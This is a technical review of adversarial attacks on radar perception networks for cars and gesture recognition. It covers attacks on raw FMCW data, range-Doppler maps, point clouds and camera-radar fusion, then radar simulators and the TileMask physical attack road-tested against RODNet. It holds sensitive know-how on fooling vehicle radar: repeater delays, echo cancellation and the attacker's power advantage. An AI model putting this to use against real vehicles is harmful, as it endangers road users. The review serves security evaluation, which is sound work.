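In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on the Raw Data*, Valtl and Issakov (2022) present three ways of computing universal patterns that alter raw samples from FMCW radar. Their other main aim was to find which parts of the raw input a network is most sensitive to, which also helps in studying ordinary interference between radars. On a gesture-recognition dataset, the patterns reduced accuracy from 97.0% to as little as 16.5%, where random guessing would give 12.5%. On a driving dataset, a network that outputs a steering value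 between −1 and 1 was wrong by up to 0.3, or 15% of the full range. Valtl and Issakov also report a successful test of the steering attack on a demonstrator.

The steering figure is a maximum, and a typical error may be much smaller. The effect on a car would also depend on how long the error lasted. An error in a single frame hardly changes a car's path, but the same error over two seconds could take the car out of its lane.

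### Radar maps

Early attacks on radar maps came from research on smart homes. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, a team at Ghent University attacked networks that recognise six hand gestures from range-Doppler maps. The dataset contains 2,347 gestures by nine people, and no person appears in both the training and test sets. Each input is a sequence of 50 maps, each of 80 by 126 cells.

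With full knowledge of the network, the team could make it output a chosen wrong gesture in 97–100% of cases. The faster of the two methods typically changed no cell by more than about one step on a 256-step scale. Success fell to 31–79% when the attacker knew the network's design but had to train a substitute on other people's gestures, and to 18–30% when the substitute's design also differed. The team attributes the low success rates mainly to a time limit it had set for the computation, so an attacker with more time might do better.

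The same study includes an attack that changes only the padding around a gesture. The software pads gestures shorter than 50 maps to that length with copies of a median map computed from the whole dataset. An attacker with full knowledge who altered only this padding could produce the chosen wrong answer in 84% of cases for one network and 74% for another. This shows that a network can depend heavily on parts of its input that contain no gesture. The software adds the padding after the radar has finished measuring, so no radio signal can alter it. An attacker would need access to the data on their way from the radar to the network, which the study's threat model allows.

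Networks that classify maps of speed against time are fragile too. *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024), first presented at a conference in 2022, used 1,752 FMCW recordings of six human activities, which differ in the pattern of speeds that moving limbs produce. An optimised attack reduced the accuracy of a normally trained network to zero. Altered examples made for one network design also reduced the accuracy of a second design trained separately on the same data. Small time shifts caused classification errors without any attacker, so the weakness is partly a general sensitivity to small changes in the input. *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) continued this work with universal attacks designed to make the network output a chosen label.

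These networks only classify movements, whereas a car's detector must find an unknown number of objects in clutter, so the attacks' success rates don't apply to driving. The drop from near-certain success to 18% is more useful, because it suggests that most of an attack's success can come from knowing the network fully.

### Point clouds

Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, attacked the classification of road targets rather than gestures. Their network, R-PointNet, classifies a target from radar points collected over a few frames. Their radar-specific attack, R-C&W, is named after the Carlini-Wagner method, which searches for a small change that makes a network choose another class. On recorded points, they found that changes too small to distinguish could "dramatically degrade" the classification. Khan and colleagues list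 the attack as white-box.

Changes to a point cloud would be better limited by whether a radar could have reported the altered points than by whether a person would notice them. Noticeability matters for photographs, which people might look at, but nobody inspects a car's point cloud while driving. Keeping the shifts small does not guarantee that a radar could have reported them, because an attacker would need separate control over ten echoes to move ten points on one car by ten different small distances.

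### Five camera-radar models on nuScenes

Many cars combine radar with cameras, and Zhou and colleagues tested how much altered radar points matter when the camera still works. They ran five published, pretrained models on nuScenes. Two of them, CRN and RADIANT, detect objects in three dimensions. The other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN, estimate depth, meaning the distance to parts of the scene in a camera image.

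The researchers left the images unchanged and either shifted the radar points' distances by 50%, 100% or 200%, removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the points, or added false points equal to 10%, 30% or 50% of the original number. Detection is scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. For depth estimation, the table gives the mean absolute error, so lower is better.

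| Model | Measure | Unaltered | 200% range error | 70% removed | 10% added | 50% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | mAP | 0.575 | 0.530 | 0.559 | 0.582 | 0.537 |
| RADIANT | mAP | 0.380 | 0.365 | 0.370 | 0.386 | 0.372 |
| RC-PDA | Depth error | 0.884 | 1.069 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.906 |
| Cam&mmWave | Depth error | 2.037 | 2.307 | 2.091 | 2.042 | 2.072 |
| DORN | Depth error | 2.258 | 2.637 | 2.307 | 2.263 | 2.291 |

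The largest range error lowered CRN's score by 8% and RADIANT's by 4%. It raised the depth models' errors by 13% to 21%, while removing or adding points raised them by about 4% at most. CRN's average position error grew only from 0.416 to 0.453 metres, although the radar points had moved by tens of metres. The nuScenes benchmark computes this average only over detections within 2 metres of a real object, so it excludes larger misplacements, which count as misses and lower the mAP instead.

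Altered camera images did far more damage. The strongest vertical blur cut CRN's mAP by 25%, and even the weakest multiplied Cam&mmWave's depth error by 3.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. Detectors of this kind commonly propose objects from the image first, keep only the radar points that fit a proposal, and give doubtful points less weight. They are therefore likely to discard a false point on an empty stretch of road before it affects the result.

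The camera and radar results are not directly comparable, because the models' scores on unaltered data differ between the two sets of tables. CRN starts at 0.473 in the camera tables and 0.575 in the radar tables, while RADIANT starts at 0.363 in the camera tables and 0.380 in the radar tables. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from different model versions or different selections of scenes. Percentage changes within one table are safer to use than differences between tables.

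The camera tests also altered only the front camera, one of six on the nuScenes cars. Several kinds of strong blur each lowered CRN's score to about 0.353. This may be the score CRN gets when only the other five cameras are usable, in which case blurring all six would lower the score further.

Adding 10% false points raised the mAP of both detectors, by 0.007 for CRN and 0.006 for RADIANT. False points should not help a detector, so the gains probably came from where the points happened to land. Other changes of that size, such as CRN's loss of 0.003 with 30% of its points removed, are therefore too small to interpret. But CRN's loss of 0.045 at the largest range error is more than six times its gain from false points.

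The loss of 0.045 is a small fraction of the 0.575 score, but probably a much larger fraction of what radar contributes to it. *SpaRC* (2024) describes another camera-radar detector for nuScenes, whose mAP rose by 0.073, from 0.375 to 0.448, when radar input was added. If radar contributes about as much to CRN, the range error removed more than half of radar's benefit.

Radar improved SpaRC's velocity estimates even more, reducing the average error by 36%. Zhou and colleagues report no velocity errors in their radar tables, and none of their three alterations targets a point's measured speed. Their finding that detectors are robust therefore doesn't cover velocity estimation, one of the main reasons for adding radar to a camera.

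### What a 200% range error would require

Zhou and colleagues do not state whether the points moved towards or away from the radar, or whether all of them moved by the same proportion. A point 20 metres away cannot move 40 metres closer, so the simplest reading is that every point moves outward by twice its distance. The 20-metre point would then appear at 60 metres. Each extra metre delays an echo by 6.67 nanoseconds, so this echo would have to arrive 267 nanoseconds late. A point at 60 metres would appear at 180, which requires 800 nanoseconds of extra delay. Any point beyond 83 metres would appear beyond the radar's listed range of 250 metres.

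A repeater, a device that receives the radar's chirp and sends it back after a delay, cannot reproduce this edit because it adds the same delay to everything it returns. With a delay of 267 nanoseconds, a repeater on a car 20 metres away creates a false point at 60 metres, as in the edited data. On a car 60 metres away, it creates one at 100 metres, whereas the edited data has it at 180. The repeater also cannot alter the echoes of other cars, which travel straight back to the radar, or the real echo of its own car, so the true points stay in the point cloud with the false one. To reproduce the edited file, an attacker would need a different delay for each object, a signal from each object's direction, and a way to suppress all the real echoes.

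If the radar's software assumed that the chirp rises at a third of its true rate, every distance would triple. The 200% test is therefore a better model of a radar that has been misconfigured, or whose software has been tampered with, than of a roadside transmitter.

The removal test also does not closely resemble a deliberate attack. An object 50 metres away has at most ten points in nuScenes. If the researchers removed 70% of all points at random, a car with ten points would keep three on average and would lose all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). An attacker who wanted to hide that car would remove only its ten points. In a cloud of 500 points, that is 2%, far less than the mildest removal in the study. The mAP might hardly change, because it averages over all the objects in the dataset.

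### How edited recordings overstate the threat

Each map in the Ghent study has 10,080 cells that can be adjusted separately. A false echo has only about four adjustable properties, which are its distance, speed, strength and phase, so even with 20 false echoes an attacker could choose only about 80 numbers. The Ghent team's paper *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* also cautions that small changes to a range-Doppler map, unlike those to a photograph, may make it invalid as data.

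Gradient methods also lower the power of some cells. To do this by radio, an attacker must cancel an echo with a signal of opposite phase. Even if the signal matches the echo's strength perfectly, cutting the power by 90% requires the phase to be right to within about 18 degrees. At 77 GHz, this is a timing error of 0.7 picoseconds, or 0.2 millimetres of signal travel, and two cars on a road cannot keep their distance that steady.

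Editing a recorded file also lets an attacker time the noise perfectly. In the pulsed radar that Guesmi and Alouani used, late noise lands on later samples, but in FMCW radar a delay also changes the beat frequency. If an attacker's copy of the example chirp from the first section arrives 10 nanoseconds late, its beat signal shifts by 1 MHz, which corresponds to 1.5 metres, or 40 distance cells of 3.75 centimetres. With 256 samples per chirp, the same delay is less than a tenth of one sample. Noise that still works when shifted along the samples might fail against an FMCW radar, because it would also have to work when shifted in frequency.

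The problem also occurs outside radar. In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) call attacks on images and audio "notoriously easy" to generate digitally but much harder to carry out in the real world. Their attack on time series does not depend on timing and consists mainly of frequencies already present in the data. Guesmi and Alouani arrived at an attack with the same two properties after their earlier designs failed.

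### How edited recordings understate the threat

Zhou and colleagues did not optimise their alterations against any of the five models, and doing so can make a large difference. Guesmi and Alouani compared optimised and random noise of the same length and maximum strength (ε = 0.02). The optimised noise caused errors more than 54% of the time, and the random noise 17%. Their radar and task differ from those of the camera-radar models, so the ratio may not carry over, but it is a good reason not to treat the small losses on nuScenes as an upper limit.

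The filtering that protected the detectors also depends on false points not matching the camera image. A false point that fits an object proposed from the image could pass the filter and distort the object's estimated position. Zhou and colleagues measured the average effect of added points, which doesn't show how harmful the worst placement would be.

Defences look stronger than they are when they are tested only against a fixed attack. Guesmi and Alouani retrained their network on altered signals (adversarial training), which reduced the effect of weak noise but did not stop stronger or continuously repeated noise. They also tried a filter, which worked well until they redesigned the noise to pass through it.

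Limiting how much an attack may change the recorded data can also understate what a real attacker could do. Such limits come from research on images, where the change is supposed to be invisible to people, and a radio attacker need not respect them. An attacker's signal also has a power advantage over radar echoes because it travels only one way. Its received power falls with the square of the distance, while that of an echo from an object of fixed size falls with the fourth power. Doubling the distance therefore reduces the attacker's received power to a quarter and the echo's to a sixteenth.

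In every radar test, the camera-radar models also received intact camera images, and their scores were averaged over the whole test set. The same false points could do more harm on a foggy night, when camera images contain little information to check them against.

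## Radar simulators and how their accuracy is checked

Simulators compute radar echoes from a model of the scene instead of taking them from a recording, and they provide level 2 evidence on the validation scale. They vary widely in how much physics they include. The most exact simulators are too slow to simulate a street scene, and several fast ones leave out the phase of the echoes, which determines whether two reflections strengthen or cancel each other.

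### Full-wave solvers

Full-wave solvers compute electric and magnetic fields using Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism. A typical solver divides space into small cells and, at each tiny time step, updates every cell's fields from those of its neighbours. This single calculation accounts for reflection, interference and the bending of waves around edges. *RadarSplat* describes such solvers as the most accurate way to simulate radar, but says they require a lot of computation.

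The method requires a lot of computation because the wavelength is short, 3.9 millimetres at 77 GHz. With ten cells per wavelength, a common rule of thumb, a box just large enough for a car (4.5 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres) needs about 200 billion cells. A cube 10 centimetres across needs only 17 million, so the method suits a small object or a piece of bodywork better than a road. Researchers still have to supply the exact shapes and materials, and to model the radar's electronics and software separately.

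### Ray tracing and the facet sum

Ray tracing models radar waves as straight paths instead of computing their electromagnetic fields. *RadSimReal* (Bialer and Haitman, 2024) describes the usual steps. A graphics engine builds a 3D scene, and the program traces paths from the radar to the surfaces and back. It gives each reflection point a strength that depends on material, orientation and distance. It then computes the signal that a particular antenna array would receive, adds noise and applies the radar's signal processing.

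A facet model divides each object into small surface patches and adds up their echoes. For one chirp, the beat signal is

s(t) = Σ Aₖ exp[ j2π(f₀τₖ + μτₖt) ], with τₖ = 2Rₖ/c

The echo from patch k has an amplitude Aₖ and a delay τₖ set by the round-trip distance 2Rₖ. The chirp starts at frequency f₀ and rises at a rate μ, so the echo produces a tone with beat frequency μτₖ and a phase set by f₀τₖ. If an echo bounces off several surfaces, the length of the whole path replaces 2Rₖ. *RadarTwin* (Bejerano, Cherian and colleagues, 2026) simulates raw samples this way, with one such term for each traced path and a phase that advances from chirp to chirp if the object moves.

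Ray tracers handle mirror-like reflections well, but they need additional models for scattering from rough surfaces and for waves that bend around edges. Every extra bounce also adds computation. The simulation also requires details of the radar's hardware and software that suppliers often keep secret, as Bialer and Haitman point out.

Bialer and Haitman's simulator, RadSimReal, avoids this requirement by using the radar's point spread function, the blurred spot that a single small reflector leaves in the radar's output. They measure it by pointing the radar at an isolated pole. The simulator then places a copy of the spot at every reflection point. Cutting off the spot's faint outer parts while keeping 99% of its energy means this step needs about 1,000 times less computation than the conventional calculation. *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (2025) measured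 about 0.6 seconds per frame for RadSimReal and gives a figure of 5 seconds or more for traditional physical simulators.

### What one millimetre changes

Suppose two patches return echoes of equal amplitude A, and one patch is farther from the radar by a distance Δ. Its echo travels 2Δ farther, so the combined power is

P = 2A² [ 1 + cos(4πΔ/λ) ]

At Δ = 0 the echoes reinforce each other and the power is 4A². If Δ is a quarter of a wavelength (0.97 millimetres at 77 GHz), the extra path is half a wavelength, so the echoes arrive in opposite phase and the power drops to zero. Even if one echo has only 80% of the other's amplitude, the same shift reduces the power by a factor of 81, or 19 decibels.

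That millimetre hardly affects the measured distance. Even a radar with 4 GHz of bandwidth has a range resolution of 3.75 centimetres, far too coarse to separate the two patches. A simulated car can therefore appear in the right place but with the wrong brightness.

Ordinary modelling errors are large enough to cause this. For example, a flat facet 10 centimetres wide that models bodywork with a 1-metre radius of curvature deviates from the true surface by up to 1.25 millimetres.

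Distance errors of a few millimetres tend to average out over many patches. If the phases are random, the expected power is the sum of the patches' individual powers, whatever their exact distances. A simulator with such errors can therefore still reproduce the average power a car reflects to the radar over many angles, but it cannot reliably predict the angle at which the car reflects almost none.

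### Radar inside driving simulators

CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, comes with a simple radar. The user sets a field of view and a number of points N, and the software sends rays in N random directions and returns the places where they hit something. In *A Realistic Radar Simulator for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2025) note that this radar leaves out noise, signal processing and surface materials. Covering a simulated car with radar-absorbing material would therefore not change the output. An earlier draft, *A Realistic Radar Simulation Framework for CARLA*, also mentions wrong speed readings for moving vehicles.

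Srivastava and colleagues built a replacement, C-Shenron, based on *SHENRON* (Bansal, Reddy and Bharadia, 2023). SHENRON starts from a lidar scan and camera images because earlier simulators needed detailed 3D meshes and took hours. C-Shenron treats the points of a simulated lidar scan as reflectors and uses CARLA's label for each surface to set how strongly it reflects. Users can choose the number of antennas, the chirp and the sensor's position. CARLA pauses while the radar data are computed. But the lidar points are much more than a millimetre apart, so the scan lacks the fine surface shape that determines phase.

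To test C-Shenron, Srivastava and colleagues trained a driving model on about 850,000 simulated frames and had it drive 14 CARLA routes five times. The driving score was 79.2 out of 100 with a camera and four simulated radars, and 76.8 with a camera and lidar. Removing the front radar lowered the score to 35.9. Both training and testing took place in CARLA, so these scores don't measure how closely the simulated radar resembles a real one.

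*RLM* (2025) trained its network on 879,383 simulated frames from C-Shenron and tested it on real data from RADIATE. The simulated sensor was an array with 86 virtual antennas, whereas RADIATE was recorded with a rotating scanner. Any loss of performance therefore combines the simulator's errors with the effect of changing radar type.

### Simulators learned from recordings

Other simulators fit a model to real recordings. In *There and Back Again*, Weston, Parker Jones and Posner (2020) trained a network to turn simulated elevation maps into radar images. They used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones and the first is adjusted to make its images harder to distinguish.

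RadarSplat represents a street as many soft 3D blobs called Gaussians, each with a position, a shape and a reflection strength. The software adjusts them until the computed radar images match the recorded ones, and can then compute 4.5 images per second from new positions. A separate model accounts for ghost echoes that repeat behind a real object, and a noise probability attached to each blob accounts for receiver overload and grainy background noise. The method needs recordings of each place and works only for static scenes.

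*RadarGen* (Fidler, Ding and colleagues, 2025) generates radar point clouds from camera images. Its diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by estimates of depth, object type and motion from the images. The same images can produce different point clouds, which reflects the randomness of real radar. An attack tested on such a model would have to cause a larger change than this normal variation. The model can also generate made-up points in areas the cameras cannot see.

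Ctrl-RS, the simulator in *Controllable Radar Simulation with Waveform Parameter Embedding* (previously titled *Simulate Any Radar*), combines physics with machine learning. It takes reflection points from lidar, camera or radar data, along with four numbers that describe how the radar blurs a single point in distance, speed and angle. A network then computes the complete range-angle-Doppler tensor in 0.04 seconds. Including scene preparation, each frame takes 0.3 to 1.3 seconds.

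RadarSplat and Ctrl-RS save time partly by ignoring phase. RadarSplat adds up the power of all reflectors at the same distance and angle, and Ctrl-RS describes each reflection point only by its intensity. Ctrl-RS's network may learn from real data what interference typically looks like, but its input lacks the millimetre-scale distances needed to predict whether particular echoes cancel. Both models are therefore unsuitable for testing attacks that cancel echoes, as are recorded power maps.

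### Image similarity

Many papers check a simulator by comparing its images with real ones. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared error, in decibels, and is higher for better matches. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

On 13 recorded drives, RadarSplat reached a PSNR of 26.06 and an SSIM of 0.51, compared with 22.66 and 0.20 for an earlier method, Radar Fields. A PSNR of 26 corresponds to a typical error of about 5% of full scale. The researchers fitted the model to four of every five frames and tested it on the fifth, so each test frame lay between frames the model had already used. Predicting the view from a new position, such as another lane, is harder.

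Rare failures can have little effect on averages like these. When the researchers switched off the model of repeating ghost echoes, PSNR fell only from 26.06 to 25.95 and SSIM from 0.51 to 0.50, because such echoes are uncommon. But the images became substantially worse in frames with severe ghost echoes.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two collections of images, and a lower value means they are more alike. Bialer and Haitman used it to compare simulated radar images with RADDet, a dataset recorded with a stationary radar in 15 street scenes. The FID was 6.54 between RADDet's training images and 10,000 simulated images, and 6.76 between its training and test images, so by this measure the simulated images resembled the training data about as closely as the real test images did.

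The Ctrl-RS team, however, obtained an FID of 18.8 for RadSimReal on the same dataset, and 1.1 for its own simulator. The two papers probably computed FID on different data or in different ways, so values from separate papers are hard to compare. The Ctrl-RS test also made the task easier for both simulators by giving them reflection points extracted from the real radar data, including points caused by noise. The simulators then rebuilt the data from these points. The test therefore measures how well a simulator reproduces the radar's blur, but not whether a model of the street would have put the reflections in the right places.

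### Comparing the same object

A stricter check is to measure a real object and simulate it in the same position. NVIDIA did this for the radar model in its DRIVE Sim software, using corner reflectors, which are metal shapes that send radar waves straight back. The real and simulated results had means and standard deviations of the same order of magnitude. NVIDIA attributes the discrepancies mainly to uncertainty about the reflectors' true positions, because the measured position of a reflector on a pole can be off by centimetres. A shift of a quarter wavelength is enough to make radar waves cancel instead of reinforcing each other, and these errors are more than ten times that large, so the test could not have checked phase. Corner reflectors are also easy to simulate, because their echo is strong and changes little with angle.

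Whole scenes are harder to reproduce. Bialer and Haitman rebuilt one street scene from a high-resolution lidar scan, sorting the points by hand into vehicles, poles, signs, roads and buildings and assigning materials to each group. The simulated and real images looked very similar, but the comparison was only visual and covered only that scene. *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) recreated real test drives in simulation and compared three radar models with the recorded data: an idealised one, one learned from measurements and a ray tracer in CARLA.

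### Training on simulated data

The most practical test is to train a network on simulated data and run it on real data. Weston and colleagues used only simulated data to train a network that segments radar images. When tested on real data, it scored within four percentage points of the same network trained on real recordings.

Bialer and Haitman ran the most detailed automotive comparison of this kind. They trained three detectors on 10,000 simulated images and tested them on RADDet, CARRADA and CRUW. The table shows the average precision of one detector, a U-Net, for cars. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

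| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on RadSimReal | Trained on another real dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADDet | 55.5 | 57.6 | 14.0 (CARRADA) |
| CARRADA | 44.7 | 44.0 | 30.8 (RADDet) |
| CRUW | 56.5 | 55.5 | – |

Simulated training data worked about as well as real data from the same dataset, and much better than real data from other scenes. On CARRADA, simulated data beat the dataset's own training data in every result except the U-Net's at this overlap threshold, where it was slightly behind. Bialer and Haitman describe the advantage on CARRADA as consistent, and suggest it probably arose because CARRADA's training set is small, at 2,208 images.

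All three datasets come from the same Texas Instruments prototype radar, so the experiment did not test whether the simulator can represent different hardware. It also covered only cars, whose echoes are stronger than those of pedestrians and cyclists.

In the Ctrl-RS experiments, whether simulated data worked better than real data for training depended on the task. For detecting objects in range-Doppler maps, training on simulated data alone beat training on real data on both RADDet (25.9 against 24.9) and CARRADA (24.0 against 12.8). Real data gave better results on RADDet when the boxes also had to have the correct angle (55.5 against 47.7). On that task, switching from real to simulated data reduced average precision from 22.3 to 7.8 for bicycles, but only from 65.4 to 56.7 for cars.

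Fidler and colleagues reversed the test by training a detector on real radar points from trucks and running it on points from RadarGen. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.48 with real points and 0.30 with generated ones, even though about two thirds of the labelled objects had generated points inside them. If a detector misses a car in such data, the cause may be the generator rather than an attack.

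Success in these tests suggests that a simulator is useful for training detectors, but it is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate enough for attack research, because a detector can learn what a typical car looks like from data in which unusual echoes are wrong.

### Indoor and handheld radars

Three newer projects tested radar simulation indoors. Their numerical results don't apply to roads, because rooms have walls on all sides and distances of only a few metres, but two of the projects compared simulated and real signals in unusual detail.

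*Sim2Radar* (Bejerano, Tondolo and colleagues, 2026) turned single photographs of corridors into 3D scenes. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, predicted each surface's material. A ray tracer then followed radar signals through up to two bounces and summed the echoes, taking their phases into account. The simulated point clouds averaged 251 points per frame, compared with 2,057 in the real ones.

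This sparse data still seemed to help. A door detector trained first on 270 simulated frames and then on 371 real ones had an average precision of 67.5, compared with 63.9 without the simulated frames. Each figure is the mean of five runs with a standard deviation of more than 3 points, so the gain is about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance. With four smaller amounts of real data, average precision was also higher when the simulated frames were included, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. If the gain is real, simulated data can improve a detector even when it is missing seven eighths of the radar points.

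RadarTwin used a more elaborate ray tracer, with four bounces, to reproduce measurements of household objects such as cans, bottles and a mug. The team placed real objects on a turntable in front of a development board, simulated the same objects at the same positions, and compared the range profiles, which show echo strength at each distance. For a corner reflector 2 metres away, the correlation between simulated and real profiles was −0.24 when the simulation contained only the object and +0.42 when it also included the room. About 75% of the real signal's energy came from beyond the object.

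The simulator reproduced position much more accurately than signal strength. When the reflector moved along a rail towards and away from the radar, the real radar measured a movement of 0.50 metres and the simulation gave 0.51. The simulator also correctly showed metal as brighter than plastic in all nine combinations of room and distance, but greatly exaggerated the difference.

A classifier trained only on simulated data was tested on recognising 11 real objects as a robot drove past them. It was right 23% of the time in a squash court, where guessing would give 9%, and no better than guessing in a furnished atrium. RadarTwin's headline accuracy of 95.3% comes from a different test, which used 12 objects on a turntable and about 14 labelled real examples of each. The same method reached 89.7% without any simulated training data.

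For *RadarSim*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sequences of three to five minutes while walking through indoor and outdoor scenes with a handheld radar and camera. Their model learns the shape of a scene from the photographs, then adjusts it for materials such as cardboard and cloth, which radar waves can pass through. It uses the result to compute range-Doppler maps for new positions.

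RadarSim reached an SSIM of 0.821 and a PSNR of 29.08 on the last fifth of each sequence. A nearest-neighbour baseline reached an SSIM of 0.725, so a large part of the score requires no detailed model of the scene. When Chen and colleagues tested on parts of the scene away from the training positions, RadarSim's SSIM fell to 0.771 and its PSNR to 28.05. Simulating an attack is a harder test than either, because an attacker's equipment would usually add something that the recordings do not contain.

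### How an optimiser exploits simulator errors

To design a physical attack, researchers can try many candidates in simulation and keep the best, as Zhu and colleagues did for TileMask with a simulator of their own. This search makes simulator errors more harmful than they are in training. The simulated effect s of a design x is the real effect t plus an error e:

s(x) = t(x) + e(x)

Choosing the design with the largest s favours designs that work, but also designs with large positive simulator errors. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally effective, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 decibels. The best-looking design will appear almost 10 decibels better than it is. If the designs' true effectiveness instead varies as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is error.

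A simulator that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the one design that a search selects. This is likely in radar simulators that add up the echoes from many small surface patches. A search for a faint echo tends to select arrangements in which many of these echoes cancel, and the cancellation depends on millimetre-scale details that the model gets wrong. Gradient-based optimisers make the problem worse because they can follow an error step by step instead of finding it by luck.

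RadarTwin contains two examples of simulation errors that an optimiser could exploit. Its simulated objects are made of flat triangles, which caused the echo to flicker about 128 times per rotation, while echoes from real smooth objects did not flicker. An optimiser could choose an angle at which this false flicker makes the object look faint. The simulator can also produce a relation between the size of food cans and their brightness that did not appear in the real radar measurements. An optimiser could then change an object's height for a gain that exists only in simulation.

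Simulator errors can also hide attacks that would work. If a simulator does not model receiver overload or ghost echoes, a search run in it will never find an attack that relies on them, so a failed search is poor evidence that a radar is safe.

None of these simulator studies ran an attack optimiser and then measured how much less effective the attack was on hardware, so the size of this loss in automotive radar can only be estimated. It is probably smallest for attacks with a simple physical cause. For example, turning a large flat surface so that it reflects the signal away from the radar should work even if the model is a millimetre off.

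### Randomising the simulation and checking on hardware

To avoid favoring designs that depend on one exact arrangement, researchers usually vary the simulation at random and judge each design by its average result. They can vary positions, shapes, materials, noise and radar settings.

The two patches show how quickly this happens. At a spacing of a quarter wavelength their echoes cancel completely. If the spacing varies randomly around that value with a standard deviation σ, the average power, as a fraction of what the patches would return with random phases, is

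1 − exp[ −½(4πσ/λ)² ]

This is 5% at σ = 0.1 millimetres, so most of the cancellation remains. It rises to 73% at 0.5 millimetres and 99% at 1 millimetre, where there is practically no benefit.

The Ctrl-RS experiments offer some indirect support for the accuracy of simulated radar data. Adding simulated data with varied radar settings to the real training data raised detection scores from 24.9 to 28.5 on RADDet and from 12.8 to 29.1 on CARRADA. The experiments trained detectors but did not test attacks.

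Randomising helps only with the properties researchers think to vary. In RadarTwin, bottles filled with liquid were brighter on the real radar than in simulation, because radar waves pass through the plastic and reflect from the liquid. The simulator modelled only surfaces, so no choice of surface material would have represented the liquid inside. Varying too much may make an attack look weaker than it is, because the attack then has to work under impossible conditions.

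Some designs must be tested on a real radar. Testing only the design with the best simulated score is not enough, because that score is the most likely to result from a simulation error. A random sample of the designs that succeeded in simulation gives a fairer estimate of how many also work on hardware. If all ten designs in such a sample work, the share of all simulated successes that work could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Testing a few designs that failed in simulation can show whether the simulator misses real weaknesses.

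Even one measurement can correct part of the error. In RadarTwin, simulated brightness was so far off that a classifier trained on simulated data distinguished three materials with 30% to 35% accuracy, no better than guessing. Using a single recording of a corner reflector to match simulated signal levels to real ones raised the accuracy to between 48% and 51%.

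## One attack followed from simulation to the road

The study of TileMask, the attack with small reflective objects from the first section, combined stages that most studies cover separately. Zhu and colleagues took a detector trained on a public dataset, searched for an attack design in a simulator, and then drove a car with a working radar towards a parked car that carried the objects. The detector found the parked car in 95% of frames without the objects and in 7% with them. This is level 4 evidence on the validation scale, because the radar was a development board and nothing in the moving car acted on its output.

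### The detector

*RODNet* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network of the same name, trained on data from CRUW to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists from range-angle maps alone.

RODNet reads a sequence of frames and worked best with 16, or about half a second of data. An object fixed to a car alters all 16 frames, whereas a short burst of interference would alter only some.

The network reached an average precision of 86% on CRUW's test data and 67% on the hardest scenes. Two older methods, which applied CFAR and then classified each detection, reached about 40% overall. RODNet sometimes failed even without an attacker. It missed a car with an open boot, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the unusual surface, and it missed distant cars when a nearby one returned much stronger echoes.

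### The search in simulation

Zhu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows both the preprocessing and the network. They took a 3D model of the target, a Honda sedan, from a public database, divided it into small triangles and summed the echoes from the triangles. For the surroundings, they used lidar point clouds and treated each point as a small reflecting surface, so they did not have to model whole streets by hand.

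The search favored small objects that lowered RODNet's confidence in detecting the car. It summed the results over many simulated distances, orientations, speeds and backgrounds, with random errors in the objects' positions. The final design still succeeded around 80% of the time when position errors were somewhat larger than those used in the search.

Simulated and real range-angle maps of various targets had an average structural similarity above 90%, but a high average can hide errors that matter to a detector. Zhu and colleagues do not state whether any of the compared maps included the reflective objects.

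It is also unclear how the simulator handles phase. Both of the paper's formulas for the summed signal omit the phase that each echo gets from its surface's distance (the f₀τₖ term in the previous section). If the code follows the formulas, the simulated echo strengths are unreliable. This may have helped the attack, because with little cancellation between echoes to exploit, the search would have favoured designs that deflect energy away from the radar, and those still work when the model has small errors.

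### The road test

The radar was a Texas Instruments AWR1843 board on the front of a Lincoln MKZ, the same radar model and settings as for RODNet. The team drove from 20 to 2 metres behind the Honda, ten times in each of four places. The search had used none of these places. The surroundings included trees, buildings, and passing vehicles and pedestrians.

The 40 runs without the objects gave 2,243 frames, and the 40 runs with them gave 2,316. The attack success rate was 0.93 overall and between 0.91 and 0.96 in each place. This rate counts every frame in which the network missed the car, including those it would have missed anyway, but this makes little difference because the normal detection rate was 95%.

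The attack's success depended more on distance than on location. The network never detected the car beyond 8 metres. Between 2 and 8 metres, it detected the car in 20% of frames, so the attack's success rate in that range was 0.80. An average run had 58 frames and four detections.

Angular resolution may explain part of this. With CRUW's 15-degree resolution, the radar can separate the left and right sides of a 1.8-metre-wide car only within about 7 metres. Within that range, the network receives more detail, and the objects may leave enough of it intact. The radar's viewing angle on the objects also changes fastest at close range. A radar with RaDelft's 1.33-degree resolution could separate the car's sides out to about 78 metres, and it might be much harder to fool if resolution is the main reason.

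Zhu and colleagues do not give the car's speed. At RODNet's 30 frames per second, 58 frames last 1.9 seconds, and a car that covers 18 metres in that time is travelling at about 34 km/h. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop it in 5.4 metres. If the radar first detects the obstacle at 8 metres, the system has less than 0.3 seconds to confirm it and apply the brakes, so failing to detect a car beyond 8 metres could well matter, even in slow traffic.

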